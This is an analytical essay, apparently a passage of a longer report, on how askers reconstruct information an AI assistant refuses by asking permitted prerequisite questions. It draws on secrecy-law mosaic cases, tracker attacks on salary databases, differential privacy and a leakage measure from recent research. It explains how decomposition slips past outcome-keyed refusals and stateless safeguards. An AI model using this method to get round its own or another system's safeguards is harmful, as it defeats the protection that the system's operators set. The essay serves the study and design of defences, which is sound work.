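# Recovering Restricted Information by Asking About Its Prerequisites

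## What it means to ask around a forbidden answer

Companies train AI assistants to refuse some requests because an answer might help someone do harm or might reveal a secret. Many of these refusals are outcome-keyed, meaning that the assistant refuses when a request asks for a named harmful result or when the answer would contain one. Most results depend on other things, so someone who is refused can ask about one of those instead. Such a prerequisite question need not mention the result, and the reply may be so general that the assistant would give it to anyone. Several such replies together can still give the asker all or most of the answer that the assistant withheld. Researchers call the wider technique decomposition, in which someone splits a question or task into parts, gets a separate answer to each part and combines the answers.

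### Eight towns and a map

Suppose a retailer has picked one of eight towns for a new warehouse, and its staff use an assistant that holds the plans. The assistant may not reveal the town, but it may discuss warehouses in general, since drivers and new employees need to know about them. On three different days, one employee asks it a question about this kind of warehouse: whether it needs a port nearby, whether it needs a rail link, and whether it has to be outside flood zones. The assistant answers yes each time, and the employee then looks up the towns on a public map.

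| Town | Port nearby | Rail link | Outside flood zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no |
| C | yes | no | yes |
| D | yes | no | no |
| E | no | yes | yes |
| F | no | yes | no |
| G | no | no | yes |
| H | no | no | no |

She crosses out E, F, G and H after the reply about ports, C and D after the reply about rail, and B after the reply about floods, which leaves only A of the eight candidates. The outcome-keyed rule never applied, because she never asked for the town and the assistant never named one.

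The example is tidier than real cases. Its three features vary independently, so each reply rules out half of the remaining towns. If every port town on the map also had a railway, an employee who already knew that the town had a port would learn nothing from the reply about rail.

Each reply works because it states a necessary condition. Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, calls A necessary for B if the falsity of A guarantees the falsity of B. The lack of a port is therefore enough for the employee to cross a town off. A is sufficient for B if the truth of A guarantees the truth of B. Her three conditions are far from sufficient, since plenty of towns have a port, a railway and dry ground and will never get a warehouse.

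Her deduction still succeeds because she has a closed list. She knows that the retailer has picked exactly one of the eight towns, that the town must have all three features, and that only A has them, so the retailer must have picked A. Without the list, the same three replies would leave her with every dry, rail-connected port in the country. Swartz can list seven conditions for being a square (four sides, all straight, all equal and so on) that are each necessary and together sufficient for any figure, but the employee's conditions single out an answer only among those eight towns.

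In practice, the retailer might also relax a requirement, for example by taking a cheap site on a flood plain and building a wall round it. The reply about flood zones then makes town B less likely without ruling it out, and the three replies together leave the employee more confident in A but not certain. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, quantify such shifts in belief, which they call impermissible information leakage. According to *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), even a system that returns only short, typed answers can, through repeated queries, reveal private facts that language models may otherwise withhold.

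### When the answer is a skill

The employee wanted a fact that the assistant already had, and the replies narrowed down the possible answers. Other askers want an ability, and the replies give them parts of a skill that they have to put together themselves. We can call the first form "narrowing" and the second "assembly", and they fail in different ways.

Suppose an assistant may not tell anyone how to bake a baguette. It will still explain what yeast does, why bakers let dough rest, how steam changes a crust and much else about bread. *French baguette added to U.N. intangible cultural heritage list*, Adamson's report for the Associated Press, lists the ingredients as flour, water, salt and yeast. Someone could collect every requirement the assistant knows and still bake a bad loaf. Campus France's *The UNESCO crowns the French baguette bread* quotes UNESCO as saying that the bread takes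 "specific knowledge and techniques" and that the results vary with temperature and humidity.

Part of the trouble is that the list of requirements has no end. Swartz discusses a textbook whose author gave five conditions for hearing music from a Walkman, a portable cassette player, and claimed that together they were sufficient. They included conditions such as the player being in working order and the batteries being good. Swartz's students found more: the listener must not be deaf, the tape must not have reached the end of the reel, and the listener must not die between pressing the button and hearing the music. Swartz sees no practical limit to how many could be added. This would not trouble someone who was only narrowing down the possibilities. Once three requirements had left the warehouse employee with one town, she could leave a hundred others unasked.

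Some necessary conditions help us recognise a thing but not make it. If every good baguette has a crisp crust, a judge can reject a loaf without one, but a baker still doesn't know how to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* distinguishes two relations that are often confused because the word "if" can express both. Someone's opening a locked door without force is a ground for inferring that she used the key, while her use of the key is a reason why the door opened. Narrowing requires only grounds for inference, but assembly requires knowing what brings the result about.

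Gilbert Ryle thought that even a complete set of facts would not be enough to know how to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates the dispute that followed with a swimming lesson. An instructor points to a swimmer and tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil believes this, and it is true, but the pupil might still drown if thrown into the pool. Intellectualists, who hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing facts, reply that the pupil knows the right fact only by observation, while swimming requires grasping it under a "practical" mode of presentation. Critics find that notion obscure, or suspect that it assumes the know-how it was meant to explain.

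We don't need to settle this dispute here, because both sides accept that the pupil cannot swim and disagree about what to call the thing the pupil lacks. Pavese, an intellectualist, usefully compares a practical grasp of a task to a computer program, which breaks the task into the smallest operations that the system can already execute. On this view, how far a set of replies adds up to a skill depends on who receives them. A pastry cook who can already knead, shape and judge a dough may need only the steps particular to baguettes, but steps alone are not enough for someone who has never touched dough.

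There is also a real case involving bread, which people have interpreted in opposite ways. The story, retold in strategy+business, comes from a book by the management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi. Engineers at Matsushita Electric, a Japanese manufacturer, were designing a home bread-making machine, but none of their prototypes gave dough the proper texture. Several engineers apprenticed themselves to a master baker, noticed a twisting motion in his kneading and built it into the machine. Nonaka and Takeuchi took this as proof that engineers could transfer tacit knowledge (practical knowledge that people cannot readily put into words) from a craftsman to a machine and its manual.

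Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested that claim by making bread with the machine and without it. They concluded that the machine mechanically mimics only a few of the baker's actions, and that the rest of its success comes from what other people contribute. This partly supports Ryle, since the baker's skill never passed into the manual. But the machine's owner still gets a loaf without becoming a baker, because equipment and other people's work make up for the missing skill. Lacking a skill therefore does protect against assembly, but less so where somebody sells a machine that makes up for it.

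Many tasks mix the two forms. Baking a loaf is a skill, but a baker who knows everything about it except the oven temperature is narrowing down one fact.

### Why this is not a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce the output its rules forbid. A jailbreak of the retailer's assistant would get it to name town A. The warehouse employee wanted the same information but didn't need the assistant to name the town.

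Glukhov and colleagues build their analysis on this difference. Their "security adversary" tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, and scores one if it succeeds and zero if it fails. Their "inferential adversary" tries to learn from any reply the model gives, and scores higher the more the replies raise its confidence in the forbidden answer. The employee scores zero as a security adversary and about as high as anyone could as an inferential adversary.

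The two call for different defences. A filter that blocks the names of the eight towns would stop the jailbreak but let through "such a warehouse needs a port nearby". The number of messages does not distinguish the two. Some jailbreaks run over many turns or cut a request into fragments, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that they still end in a forbidden output, so a filter on outputs could greatly limit them.

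The rule-writer does decide where the line falls. If the retailer forbade its assistant to discuss what warehouses need, the reply about ports would itself be a forbidden output, and extracting it would take a jailbreak. A rule-writer can always widen a rule this way to cover the prerequisites, but the drivers and new employees, for whom the rule was kept narrow, would then lose an assistant that could tell them about warehouses.

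### Ordinary askers, and what a safeguard can see

Most people who ask prerequisite questions have ordinary reasons. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about fireworks, which could come from someone preparing a holiday display or a school project, or from someone planning harm. OpenAI doesn't count how many askers fall into each group there, so "most" is an inference from the kind of information involved. Whatever a harmful result requires is usually required for many harmless ones too. Information with both kinds of use is called dual-use.

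Papers disagree about how widely to apply that label. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of how models treat people who want help getting round unjust or absurd rules, counts knowledge as dual-use only if it is "independently dangerous", meaning someone could take it from the reply and do harm with it in a completely different setting. The fact that warehouses need ports plainly fails that test. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle people looking for information, includes a broader test in its rubric, which gives a response zero if reading it brings a harmful actor measurably closer to their goal. Applied to the retailer's secret, that standard would give zero to the very first reply, which narrowed the employee's options from eight towns to four. But a grader could only see that the reply had helped her by knowing what she was after and that she had a map.

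"Closer than before" also raises the matter of what the asker had to begin with. Uplift is the ability that a person or a weaker model gains from a system, beyond what they had without it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define it for a set of harmful tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of the tasks that an attacker completes with the help of a strong, guarded model, and r_weak is the share that a weaker model without safeguards completes alone. If the weak model manages 30 tasks in 100 and the attacker with both models manages 55, the uplift is 25 percentage points. By the same reasoning, an employee who had already read the three requirements in a logistics handbook would gain nothing from hearing them again. For assembly the quantity of interest is what people can do with the replies, which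 is why researchers have resorted to laboratory trials.

Safety training has mostly worked on one request at a time. OpenAI's earlier production models learned to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the prompt. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), the technical paper behind OpenAI's change of method, argues that this all-or-nothing choice works badly for dual-use requests, which a model can often answer safely at a high level. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched from judging the user's apparent intent to judging the safety of the model's output. This is a sensible fix for a single answer that contains too much detail, but the retailer's assistant gave answers with hardly any detail, and each was safe on its own.

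A stateless safeguard evaluates each request or conversation alone. Brown and colleagues observe that standard monitors work this way, and they propose stateful monitors, which keep a record of what each account has asked and received and use it to evaluate new requests. In the warehouse case, a stateless safeguard would process a question about ports on Monday, railways on Wednesday and floods on Friday, and nothing in any single question would justify an objection. A stateful monitor could consider the three together, but it would then have to distinguish the employee with the map from a trainee in the loading bay who asked the same three questions to learn the job.

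## Precedents in secrecy law and statistical databases

American judges and government statisticians dealt with versions of the warehouse problem long before AI assistants existed. Judges had to decide whether an agency could withhold a document that was harmless by itself because a reader might combine it with others. Statisticians wanted to publish totals about groups of people without letting readers work out the figure for any one person.

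In secrecy law, the mosaic theory holds that pieces of information that mean little separately can reveal a secret when combined. A federal appeals court gave an early version in 1972, in a dispute over what Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, could publish. The court observed that the significance of one item may depend on many others, so an informed reader may learn a great deal from something that looks trivial to an outsider. Agencies later used the argument in cases under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and in lawsuits where the government claimed a privilege to keep state secrets out of court.

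### Halkin v. Helms

The best-known statement of the theory is in Judge Robb's opinion in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued the National Security Agency (NSA) and others, alleging that the NSA had intercepted their international messages without warrants. Much about the programmes was already public, including that the NSA had put about 1,200 Americans on its watchlists at one time or another and had sent other agencies about 2,000 reports. The plaintiffs wanted to know whether the NSA had intercepted their own messages.

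The plaintiffs argued that confirming or denying that the NSA had intercepted their messages would be harmless, since it wouldn't identify the circuits the agency monitored or the methods it used. Robb called this argument naive. A person whose messages had been intercepted would know which circuits he had used, and so would the foreign organisations he had written to. A foreign government that had corresponded with several plaintiffs could compare those whose messages were intercepted with the rest.

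Suppose an embassy had written to four of the plaintiffs, two over one telegraph line and two over another. If the NSA confirmed that it had read the messages to one pair and denied reading the messages to the other, the embassy would have good reason to switch lines, even though nobody had asked which line the NSA was monitoring. The embassy's own records of which line carried each message would serve the same purpose as the warehouse employee's map. Denials would be as useful to the embassy as confirmations, so the government asked to give neither.

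The appeals court agreed. It also reversed a lower court's order that the government answer questions about one of the two programmes, which the lower court had issued because so much about that programme was already public. Robb held that judges owe "utmost deference" to such claims and need only find a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. The government gave its fuller explanation in classified statements that the plaintiffs' lawyers could not read.

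Robb also wrote that in an ordinary records case, a lawyer who ingeniously restates a refused request often ends up with all the material desired. He thought this could not work in *Halkin*, because the fact of interception was itself vital to the plaintiffs' claim and they needed proof of it. An embassy, by contrast, could act on a good guess about a telegraph line. In the terms that Glukhov and colleagues use for language models, the proof was a forbidden output and the guess was an inference.

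### Harmless items that are secret together

Classification officers deal with the same problem before anything reaches a court. Under President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), they may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that is not apparent from the separate items. That relationship must also meet the usual standard for secrecy, which requires an official to expect that disclosure would damage national security and to be able to identify or describe the damage. The order is still in force. In *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification, described it as the source of the current rules.

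Some classifiers think it is a mistake to classify compilations of unclassified information. Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, argued from what officials in the nuclear programme sometimes called the keystone principle, which forbids dividing a secret into parts that are all unclassified. He compared a secret to a picture cut into puzzle pieces. If every piece is public, an adversary can assemble the picture, so classifying the government's own assembled copy does not keep the picture secret. Officials should instead have classified at least one piece.

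If the assistant in the warehouse example withholds the reply about ports, the employee learns only that the town has a rail link and lies outside flood zones. That leaves A and E, so she can no longer identify the town, but she has still cut eight candidates to two. The choice of which reply to withhold is also arbitrary, because ports are no more sensitive than railways and withholding any one of the three replies would leave two towns.

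Quist's arithmetic in support of his rule is less convincing. He assigns a damage of 1 to the release of a Confidential item (the lowest level of secrecy) and 0 to the release of an unclassified one, so any number of unclassified items adds up to no damage. This assumes that damage is additive, but the third reply about the warehouse did damage only because the employee had the other two. Quist could answer that one of the replies was therefore never harmless, and he does tell classifiers to imagine an expert reader who already knows everything unclassified on the subject. That precaution is sensible for a small technical programme with a written guide, but it makes the status of each item depend on everything else in circulation, which changes every day.

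*Taylor v. Department of the Army* shows how hard it is to stop people from collecting unclassified pieces of classified information. As Quist recounts, a newspaper reporter asked for readiness ratings for all 168 of the Army's major combat units. An Army regulation described the ratings of a single unit as unclassified. The trial judge ordered the Army to release them all, partly because different people could each have asked for one unit's ratings and pooled the answers. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt very early. An appeals court sided with the Army in 1982, but the Army had already, in effect, applied the keystone principle by changing its regulation to make even a single unit's ratings Confidential.

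Congress set a separate and much broader rule for nuclear weapons information in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Executive orders govern almost all other classification, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) explains. The Act restricts all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has released it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it. Obama's order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, but the government has read the Act as also covering what private citizens work out for themselves.

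It relied on that reading in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said he had used public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article was still restricted, and a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred its publication. Warren found that the article contained important concepts that were not public. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base and skilled scientists, but he thought it might help a country with both to build one faster.

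The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published a letter by another private researcher on similar material. *The Progressive* printed the article in November. No higher court decided whether the government may restrain a citizen from publishing his own deductions. The born-secret rule covers a whole subject, including prerequisites, so it avoids the main weakness of an outcome-keyed refusal. But it could not keep secret an answer that several people could work out independently.

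### Why critics distrust the argument

According to the mosaic theory, pieces of information can reveal more when combined than they do separately. Jaffer (2010) observes in *The Mosaic Theory* that this is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that lawyers usually offer it as an argument. US intelligence officials believe the factual claim, and in 2005 they opened a centre to gather freely available material, including slogans on T-shirts. WNYC Studios pointed out in a broadcast that if American analysts can do this, foreign ones can too.

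The theory causes trouble when an agency uses it to justify withholding a particular item. Suppose an agency refuses to release its canteen's coffee bill. A foreign analyst who knew how much coffee each employee drinks could estimate the number of staff, and with last year's bill could tell whether the agency was growing. The agency doesn't have to show that any such analyst exists, and a judge can't rule it out, because some other document might always make the coffee bill revealing. The same reasoning would cover other routine records, such as the bill for paper towels.

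David Pozen made the fullest version of this objection in a 2005 Yale Law Journal article. He considered the mosaic theory essentially valid but thought agencies applied it too broadly and in ways nobody could falsify. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely. When he discussed the article with WNYC, only one challenge to a mosaic claim had succeeded in a freedom-of-information case. According to Just Security, the government has invoked the theory more often since the September 2001 attacks.

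Boing Boing (2013) relayed a report about the most ambitious use of the mosaic argument. A researcher named Shapiro had sued the FBI for some 350,000 documents, and the FBI argued that his many requests, taken together, formed a mosaic whose release could significantly damage national security. A stateful monitor judges requests together in much the same way, and it could block legitimate research, because a historian who wants to understand an agency will ask for many connected records.

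The government replies partly that judges see one file at a time and, as the court in Marchetti's case admitted, are poorly equipped to judge how it would look to someone with deep knowledge of foreign intelligence. An agency might also reveal the missing piece by naming it in open court. Robb refused even to let the plaintiffs' lawyers attend the closed hearings, because no court order can prevent an accidental disclosure. The FBI claimed some evidence that requesters could piece together restricted information from what was released. Judge Williams later described a 1982 article by William Webster, then the bureau's director, about an FBI test called "Operation Mosaic", which concerned seemingly innocuous information released under the Act.

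These are good reasons to hear some evidence in private, but they don't help a judge tell a real mosaic from a harmless record such as a coffee bill. For that, the agency must identify what the collection adds. Quist describes a 1978 case in which someone requested the titles of National Security Council studies. Many titles were unclassified, but the full list was in date order, and the government explained that foreign analysts could use it to see which issues had worried the president and when. The court let the government withhold that list but left the requester free to ask later for the unclassified titles in scrambled order. A claim this specific can be tested, in this case by checking whether the order of the titles reveals anything.

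Courts have also used the theory against the government. As emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* recounts, the appeals court in Washington applied it in 2010 in *United States v. Maynard*, a case about police tracking a car with GPS. The court reasoned that a month of someone's journeys reveals far more than any single trip.

Securities law differs again by letting people complete the mosaic. US law forbids certain trades based on material non-public information, meaning undisclosed facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. But an analyst may notice more lorries leaving a factory, read in a trade magazine that cardboard has become cheaper, learn from the company that it has changed a minor supplier, and conclude that profits will rise. The Securities and Exchange Commission confirmed in 2000 that a company may give an analyst a non-material fact even if,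 unknown to the company, that fact completes a picture that is material as a whole. The defence fails if even one of the pieces is illegal to trade on. Raj Rajaratnam, a hedge-fund manager, claimed in 2011 that his trades were based on such research, but a jury convicted him of insider trading.

So securities regulators evaluate each piece of information alone and accept whatever analysts infer from the combination. They allow this because conclusions drawn from scattered facts make share prices more accurate. An intelligence agency has no such reason to want outsiders to combine what they learn.

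### A table of a hundred salaries

In 1982, according to a Department of Justice summary, the trial court in *Arieff v. Department of the Navy* let the Navy withhold the total quantities of prescription drugs supplied to the office that treats members of Congress. The records named no patients, but the court reasoned that someone who knew what the drugs were for might learn intimate details about them. An appeals court rejected that reasoning the following year because the totals created only a possibility of exposing anyone.

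Statisticians can often replace such arguments with a calculation. Suppose a company keeps a database of its 100 employees' salaries. Managers may ask for the total pay of any group, but not for one person's pay. The software therefore blocks totals for a single person. It also blocks totals for more than 98 people, since otherwise a manager could subtract the total for 99 people from the total for all 100 to get the remaining person's pay.

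One department has ten members, nine men and one woman. A manager asks for two totals:

- the whole department earns 600,000;
- the men in the department earn 535,000.

The woman earns the difference, 65,000. Both groups are well within the limits, and the manager never asked for a total over one person. Computer scientists call this a tracker attack, because the larger permitted group lets the attacker track down someone they could not query directly.

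Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed in 1979 that a more general tracker works even if the limit is raised. Suppose the software now requires each total to cover at least 10 people and at most 90, which blocks the total for the nine men. The 40 employees in the east building earn 2,200,000 in total, and the 60 in the west building earn 3,300,000. The manager asks for two more totals, one for each building, and words each to include "any woman in that department" as well. The woman works in the east building, so the first total stays at 2,200,000 and the second rises to 3,365,000. Subtracting the original totals, which sum to 5,500,000, from the new sum of 5,565,000 gives her salary of 65,000 again.

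Each of the four totals covers 40 to 61 people, and the manager doesn't need to know which building she works in. The method works for any minimum up to a quarter of the table, if the attacker can find a suitable group to use in place of the buildings. If a company set the minimum much higher, its database would allow hardly any useful queries.

### Checking the questions together

Unlike a limit on group size, which checks each query separately, query auditing takes past answers into account. The software records every answer it gives and blocks a new one if the answers together would determine someone's salary. When the answers are totals, each is an equation, and the software checks whether the equations can be solved for any one person's salary. It would give the manager the department's total and then block the total for the nine men.

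Auditing also has difficulties. If the software keeps a separate record for each manager, two of them can ask for one total each and combine the answers, which is the trial judge's point in *Taylor*. If it keeps one record for everybody, answering one manager's early question can force it to refuse a later question that another manager needs answered. For some other kinds of data and query, the check is too slow to be practical.

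A refusal can also reveal the secret. Suppose a manager learns that the highest salary among Ann, Bob and Carol is 90,000, and then asks for the highest between Ann and Bob. If one of those two earns 90,000, the software can safely repeat that figure, since Carol might earn anything up to it. If neither does, the answer would show that Carol earns 90,000, so the software blocks it. But a manager who knows how the software works can draw the same conclusion from the block. To be safe, the software therefore has to decide, without looking at the salaries, whether to answer. The government asked for something similar in *Halkin*, where it refused to confirm or deny that any person was under surveillance, because refusing only for those who were would have identified them.

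### Differential privacy

Another approach is to answer the question but add a large enough random error. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that if a database answers enough questions about n people with errors much smaller than the square root of n, an attacker can reconstruct nearly all of a column of yes-or-no entries. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith published a precise standard for how much error is enough, which became known as differential privacy.

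Take two databases, D and D′, that are identical except that one person's record is missing from D′. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, including any one person makes no output much more or less likely. The number ε (epsilon) sets how much. At ε = 0.1 the probabilities can differ by about 10 percent, and at ε = 1 by a factor of about 2.7.

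For the salary table, suppose nobody earns more than 200,000, so one person can change a total by at most that amount. A standard method adds random error to each total, drawn from the Laplace distribution, which is bell-like with a sharp peak. The average size of the error is 200,000 divided by ε, or 200,000 when ε = 1. The manager who subtracts one noisy total from another then gets 65,000 with an average error of 300,000, so he learns almost nothing about the woman's pay.

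The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, including facts published years later. Unlike a judge in a mosaic case, the statistician therefore doesn't have to guess what other pieces an adversary holds. The standard also covers repeated questions, because their values of ε add up. Ten answers at ε = 1 have a combined ε of 10, which makes the guarantee almost worthless because the probabilities can then differ by a factor of more than 20,000.

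Differential privacy makes answers less accurate, especially for small groups. An average error of 200,000 is under 4 percent of the company's payroll of 5,500,000 but a third of the department's. If the company wants ten answers at a combined ε of 1, each must use ε = 0.1, and the average error rises to 2,000,000, which is too large for even the payroll total to be useful. That error would be negligible in the payroll of a company with a million employees. The US Census Bureau faced the same trade-off when it adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. It published state populations exactly and added noise to counts for smaller places, and some researchers who needed those counts objected.

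### Where the comparison breaks down

Two features of the salary database make all this possible. First, the secret is defined. It is a column with 100 entries, and anyone can check whether a set of answers determines one of them. Second, the set of queries is countable. One could form a vast number of groups from 100 people, but the software can compute exactly how each group's total depends on the salaries.

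General knowledge has neither feature. A forbidden answer about baking baguettes is not an entry in a column, there is no list of the questions that bear on it, and no equation connects the replies to the ability to bake. Even in the narrowing case, where the retailer's assistant does have a defined secret, it can't predict that its third reply will leave one town without information about which eight towns the employee has in mind.

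People can also get information from sources other than an assistant. The company controls access to its salary data, but anyone can read about ports in a logistics handbook. Quist made a similar point about classification when he warned against accepting the drawbacks of secrecy to protect information that an adversary can easily get elsewhere. Even a perfect record of an assistant's replies doesn't include what the asker read before the conversation.

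Differential privacy also has a different aim, which is to hide what one person's record contributes while still revealing general facts. If a colleague already knows that the woman earns 10,000 more than the company average, he can work out her salary from an accurate average. The definition doesn't count this as a breach, because he would have reached nearly the same figure if her record had been missing. For an AI assistant, the forbidden answer may itself be a general fact, such as how to do something, which doesn't depend on any particular record.

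Random error is also harder to tolerate in that setting. A payroll total that is off by 4 percent is still useful, but a driver who asks whether warehouses need a rail link is not helped if the assistant occasionally gives a false answer to protect the location of a site he has never heard of. Glukhov and colleagues adapt the statistical approach to language models with a limit on leakage that they call information censorship, but someone must first specify the forbidden answers and what the asker already believes about them.

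## Theory: how much a set of permitted answers reveals

A statistician can protect a salary table because she can calculate how much one person's pay could change a total. To do something similar for an AI assistant, Glukhov and colleagues needed to measure how far a reply moves someone towards a forbidden answer. They derive this measure from the asker's beliefs.

### Scoring an output and scoring a belief

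A security adversary tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, and it is easy to tell whether the attempt succeeded. The rule-writer lists the forbidden outputs for each possible input, so anyone who knows the list can check a reply by reading it. The model counts as secure only if no input produces an output forbidden for that input.

For an inferential adversary, reading the reply isn't enough. The rule-writer specifies a forbidden question, such as which town the retailer has picked, and the answers that nobody should learn. The score then depends on how likely the asker thought the correct answer was before the replies and how likely she thinks it is afterwards:

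leakage = p(after) × log₂[p(after) / p(before)]

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. If several answers are forbidden, their terms add up.

The logarithm alone measures the factor by which her belief has grown, but not how sure she ends up, so Glukhov and colleagues multiply it by her final belief. Someone who goes from 10 percent to 90 percent has multiplied her belief by nine, and so has someone who goes from 0.1 percent to 0.9 percent. But the first is now nearly sure of the answer, while the second still thinks it almost certainly wrong. The logarithm alone would give both about 3.2 bits. Multiplying by the final belief gives the first 2.85 bits and the second 0.03.

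For the warehouse employee, who begins by thinking all eight towns equally likely, the numbers are:

| Replies so far | Towns left | Belief in A | Logarithm alone | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 bit | 0.25 bits |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 bits | 3 bits |

Each reply halves the list, so the logarithm grows by one bit each time. The leakage grows by 0.25 bits, then 0.75, then 2. By this measure, the reply about floods accounts for two-thirds of the leakage because it came last, although it is as general as the reply about ports. If she had asked about floods first, that reply would have leaked 0.25 bits, and whichever of the other two came last would have leaked 2.

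The figure also depends on when measurement begins. If someone starts measuring on Friday, when the employee has two towns left, the reply about floods raises her belief from 1/2 to 1 and leaks 1 bit. A stateless safeguard that assumed she was still considering all eight towns would put the same reply at 0.25. Each figure is correct under its own assumptions. Leakage depends on the asker and the moment as well as the reply, so nobody can determine it from the text alone.

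### A limit on average leakage

Glukhov and colleagues then define a standard that a safe system would have to meet, which they call information censorship. The developer chooses a limit ε in bits, a number of questions k, and a group of askers described by what they already believe. The system meets the standard if no asker in the group can gain more than ε bits on average towards the forbidden answer, whichever k questions he or she asks. (Differential privacy uses the same letter for a different quantity.)

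Checking this directly is hopeless for more than a few questions. If there were only 1,000 possible questions, there would be about 166 million ways to choose three of them. So the paper proves a shortcut. If no single reply leaks more than ε on average, then

average leakage of k replies ≤ k × ε + a dependence term.

The dependence term measures how much the replies reveal about one another once the forbidden answer is known. In the warehouse example it is zero, because the choice of town determines all three replies.

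The dependence term isn't always zero. Suppose the retailer has a project in each of the eight towns and gives each a random code name. One reply gives the new warehouse's code name, Project Heron, and another is a directory that matches code names to towns. Each reply alone leaks nothing, because an employee who sees only that one still thinks all eight towns are equally likely. Together they identify the town and leak 3 bits, all through the dependence term. A limit on single replies therefore doesn't limit the total leak unless the developer can also limit this term. The developer could instead include in the group an asker who already knows the code name, for whom the directory alone leaks 3 bits. This resembles Quist's advice to imagine a fully informed reader.

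The theorem limits average leakage, so a particular conversation can leak more than the limit. Suppose again that the employee thinks all eight towns equally likely, and that the developer counts only leakage towards town A. A yes about ports leaks 0.25 bits, and a no leaks none because it rules A out. The employee expects each answer half the time, so the average is 0.125 bits. Three yeses leak 3 bits, but she expects them only one time in eight, so the average over three questions is 0.375 bits, exactly three times 0.125. In her conversation, all three replies were yes, so she learned the town.

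The theorem also assumes a stateless safeguard, one with no record of what the asker has already heard, since anyone can open a new conversation for each question. It treats the list of questions as fixed in advance, but real askers choose their next question after reading the last reply, as does the automated questioner in the paper's experiment.

### Answering one time in ten

To show that a system could meet the standard, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, a technique for protecting people who answer sensitive survey questions. With probability t the system gives its real reply, and otherwise it returns something uninformative, such as an empty message. They set

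t = ε / (the most that any single reply can leak on average),

or t = 1 if that fraction exceeds 1.

Suppose the best-informed employee the retailer worries about has narrowed the list to A and one other town. A single reply can raise her belief from 1/2 to 1, which leaks 1 bit. If the retailer allows 0.1 bits, the system can answer only one time in ten.

The original employee starts with eight possible towns and asks her three questions. She gets no real reply 72.9 percent of the time. She gets one reply 24.3 percent of the time, which leaks 0.25 bits, and two replies 2.7 percent of the time, which leak 1 bit. She gets all three replies 0.1 percent of the time, which leak 3 bits and reveal the town. The average leak is about 0.09 bits, well below the theorem's limit of 0.3 bits for three questions.

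The paper assumes that an empty message is worth nothing to honest users, so the assistant keeps only a fraction t of its value to them. For example, a driver who asks whether warehouses need a rail link gets an empty message nine times out of ten, so the assistant loses 90 percent of its value to him.

He could ask again, but so could the employee. If she repeats each of her three questions ten times, she has a 65 percent chance of getting an answer to each, and the average leakage rises to about 1.3 bits. To hold it to 0.1 bits over thirty questions, the retailer would have to divide the allowance by thirty, and the system would answer one time in 300. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of a real reply can become quite low when the guarantee must cover several questions.

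The mechanism also depends on empty messages revealing nothing. If the system sent them only in response to questions that bear on the secret, an employee who got one after asking about lighthouses would suspect that a lighthouse mattered. The system would have to send them just as often in response to unrelated questions, much as the salary software has to decide whether to answer without looking at the salaries.

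### What honest users must lose

Randomised response is crude, and a better mechanism might waste fewer answers. Glukhov and colleagues therefore also prove a limit for every mechanism that meets their standard. It treats honest users as people who want information and measures a reply's usefulness to them in bits. What such a user can learn from one reply is at most the sum of three quantities:

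- the allowed leakage, ε;
- what the user would still not know about his or her own question after learning the forbidden answer;
- what the reply reveals in favour of permitted answers to the forbidden question.

The developer has to work out this sum for every forbidden question and every kind of asker, and the smallest result is the limit.

Suppose a trainee wants to know whether the new warehouse will be near a port, so that she can decide whether to take a course on cranes. The retailer forbids learning the town, whichever of the eight it is. If she knew the town, she could answer her question from the map, so the second quantity is zero. There are no permitted answers, so the third is also zero. The answer to her question contains 1 bit of information, and with ε at 0.1, no mechanism can let her learn more than 0.1 bits of it. A colleague wants to know how many breaks the night shift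 gets. Knowing the town wouldn't tell him, so the theorem allows a full answer.

The loss therefore falls on questions that the forbidden answer would settle. Prerequisite questions are often like this, because someone who knew the whole answer would usually know what it requires. This is the theory's strongest support for the claim that a safeguard against inference must hurt ordinary askers. But the theorem gives only an upper bound, without showing that any mechanism can reach it. For questions unrelated to anything forbidden, the bound is too high to matter.

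With the third quantity, the standard counts only belief in forbidden answers. If only town A were forbidden, an assistant that convinced the employee that the answer was town D would comply perfectly. Glukhov and colleagues choose this asymmetry deliberately, because a provider has no safety reason to mind an asker's confidence in a permitted answer. They also note that steering adversaries towards permitted beliefs may be difficult. In the warehouse case, the assistant would have to lie, and it would tell the trainee the same lie.

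### How many questions it takes

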